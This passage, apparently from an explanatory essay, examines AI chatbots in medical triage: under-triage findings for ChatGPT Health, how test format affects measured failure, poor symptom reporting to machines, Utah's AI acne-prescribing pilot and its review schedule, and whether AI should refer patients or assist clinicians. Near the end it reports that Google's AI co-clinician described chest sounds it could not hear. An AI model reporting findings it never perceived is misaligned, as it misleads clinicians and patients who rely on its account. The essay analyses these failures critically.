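The chatbot under-triaged 15 of 32 emergencies without measurements and 18 of 32 with them. If missing perception had caused the errors, adding the measurements should have prevented most of them. In the fuller asthma scenario, the chatbot was told that the patient had low blood oxygen, was breathing out much less forcefully than usual and had a raised level of carbon dioxide, which together suggest that breathing may soon fail. It still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could speak in full sentences and wasn't using the neck muscles to breathe. The error was in its reasoning, which gave too much weight to the reassuring findings.

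The chatbot also responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. Three scenarios described a patient who had identified a method of suicide. In one of them, the chatbot displayed a crisis message in all 16 tests that left out measurements and in none of the 16 that included them. It never displayed one in the other two scenarios.

Missing information instead led the chatbot to refer too many patients. Of the 64 patients who could safely have stayed at home, it sent 61 to a doctor when it had only symptoms and history, and 22 when it also had measurements. A machine that lacks information can stay fairly safe by referring nearly everyone, but this wastes a lot of appointments.

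The 52 per cent figure also depends on how the chatbot had to answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues made it choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave six other models the basic version of each scenario. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 8 of 48 emergencies. When they answered patient-style messages in their own words, they under-triaged half, but every answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. Many answers also told the patient to check something and seek help sooner if it was abnormal, which a single-message test can't follow up.

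Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that it is safe. The original test is still good evidence that a chatbot can misjudge a dangerous illness even when it has the right measurements, though not of how often this happens to people at home, who can answer questions but rarely know the carbon dioxide level in their blood.

### When the patient is the sensor

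A person using a text chatbot at home has to notice the signs and describe them, and people seem to describe them less well to a machine. In *Reduced symptom reporting quality during human–chatbot versus human–physician interactions*, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, telling some that an AI chatbot would read the report and others that a doctor would. The reports written for a chatbot were less useful for judging urgency.

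SciTechDaily reports the same trend among participants who actually had the symptoms. Most participants were only imagining them, and might have made more effort if they had been in real pain. The reports for doctors were also short, averaging about 256 characters, or roughly two sentences. Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* notes that a chatbot that asks follow-up questions could recover some of what people leave out.

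Follow-up questions don't solve the whole problem. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified 95 per cent of medical conditions when given the scenarios directly, but accuracy fell below 35 per cent when people presented the same kind of scenario in conversation. The researchers explain in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that users left out information and chatbots misinterpreted details. Chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but the user didn't notice or remember it.

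A column in BMJ Future Health (2026) objects to blaming patients for describing their symptoms poorly to a machine. Patients usually have symptoms that point to several possible diagnoses, and sorting through them is part of a doctor's job. A machine that needs a tidy description from the patient doesn't do that part of the job.

### What Utah allows

Regulators in Utah have let AI make some treatment decisions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that a system from Nolla Health can now start patients on acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first for the United States. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

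Physicians review the acne prescriptions less closely as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

This schedule should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 would be

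0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

How many errors a physician's review catches also depends on what she can see. If she has only the information the AI had, she can notice that it misinterpreted something but not that it never received an important sign.

The restrictions on treatment probably protect patients more than the reviews do, because they limit the harm that poor perception can cause. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, for example, a powerful oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If the system mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient is likely to lose some weeks on an ineffective cream.

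### Four tasks compared

Prescription renewals and acne care are among the easier tasks to automate. The table compares renewals and rashes in general with two harder problems, a baby with a fever and an acute abdomen (sudden, severe abdominal pain that may need surgery). The signs listed are the ones doctors ordinarily look for.

| Task | Signs needed | Can a machine get them? | Cost of a miss |
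|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Blood pressure, blood tests, side effects | Mostly, from records, home devices and questions | Usually low and slow to appear |
| Assessing a rash | Colour, shape, spread, texture, whether it fades under pressure | Partly, from photographs and with the patient's help | Usually low, but a few rashes are deadly |
| Judging a feverish infant | Alertness, cry, breathing, skin colour, feeding | Partly, from video, sound and a parent's answers | Possible death within hours |
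| Examining an acute abdomen | Where it hurts, tense or rigid muscles, other signs of internal bleeding or infection | Poorly without a trained hand or a scan | Possible death within hours |

Even a prescription renewal can go wrong if the patient has changed. A man whose blood pressure pills suited him last year may since have lost weight and started to feel faint when he stands up. A machine can ask about dizziness and request a new blood pressure reading, but a doctor who saw him might also notice that his clothes no longer fit and check for cancer. Automating the renewal may remove the only appointment at which somebody would have noticed his weight loss, even if the machine renews the prescription correctly.

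A patient with a rash can do part of the examination by pressing a clear glass against the skin to see whether the spots fade. If they don't fade and the patient has a fever, the rash can be a sign of a life-threatening blood infection. Software has to prompt the patient to do this check, because the rash may look harmless in an ordinary photograph.

A camera can show how hard a feverish baby is breathing, and a microphone can pick up a weak cry. The difficult part is deciding which children to refer to hospital. In the Flemish study of gut feeling, 6 of the 3,369 children whose doctors had a reassuring impression had a serious infection, or about 1 in 560. If, for illustration, missing an infection were 600 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, a visit would be worthwhile for any child whose risk was above 1 in 600.

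The doctors' gut feeling singled out 46 of the 3,369 children, whose risk of serious illness was about 1 in 23. The risk for the other 3,323 was 1 in 831, low enough to send them home, though 4 of them would turn out to be seriously ill. Under these assumptions, a machine with all the information except the doctor's gut feeling would have to send every child to hospital, and adding that one piece of perception would avoid more than 3,300 visits. Without it, the machine could be as safe as the doctors, or safer, but it would send so many children that it would overwhelm the hospital.

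An acute abdomen is the hardest of the four. A patient on video can press on her own abdomen and say where it hurts, but she can't easily judge whether the muscles are tightening involuntarily. No robot is ready to check this for her, and a scan requires a trip to hospital. A machine could still help by recognising that she needs to go.

### Refer the patient or assist the clinician?

One view is that machines should handle routine care alone and refer everyone else to a clinician, which would give doctors more time for patients who need to be seen and touched. This depends on the machine detecting when a case exceeds what it can perceive, and there are reasons for concern. ChatGPT Health kept a patient with failing lungs out of the emergency department, and Google's AI co-clinician reported chest sounds it had no way of hearing.

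Fixed rules would make the machine's judgement less important. A developer could require it to refer all sudden abdominal pain, all feverish babies and any rash that doesn't fade, however confident its diagnosis. Utah's short list of treatments is a rule of this kind. Fixed rules still fail when the machine is wrong about which problem the patient has. In the Boston clinic, two patients had to leave the study because their chats revealed a different problem from the one they had booked for.

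The other view is that AI should only assist clinicians. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, patients can use chatbots to summarise test results or prepare questions for a doctor, but chatbots are much weaker at judging how urgently someone needs care. The Kenyan study is the best evidence for this approach, because clinicians remained in charge and made fewer errors with AI's help.

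However, having a clinician in charge is not a complete safeguard. In the Boston study, clinicians who returned a survey said in 16 of 60 cases that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment. Supervisors there also worried that doctors would rely on AMIE too heavily or fixate on its first suggestion.

The strongest objection to using AI only as an aid is that many patients have no clinician for it to assist. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care physicians in almost every country. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Advisory Board (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day. Someone who can't get an appointment may have to choose between a machine with limited perception and no medical attention.

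Whether the machine helps depends on what people would have done without it. In an invented example, it recognises 60 per cent of serious illnesses and everyone follows its advice. In a remote district, only 20 of every 100 seriously ill people would otherwise have gone to a clinic. The machine sends 48 of the other 80, but wrongly reassures 8 of the 20 who would have gone anyway, so 40 more people go. In a city where 90 of the 100 would have gone, the same machine sends 6 extra people and keeps 36 at home, so 30 fewer go.

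A developer could reduce the harm by never letting the machine advise anyone against seeing a clinician. The remote district could also train a local health worker to take a temperature, measure blood oxygen, press on an abdomen and report the findings to the machine. That would be closer to the conditions in which MAI-DxO did so well, although a health worker might miss a sign, which MAI-DxO's Gatekeeper never did. The district would also need transport and a clinic with room for 48 more patients, because a referral only helps patients who can get to the clinic and be seen there.
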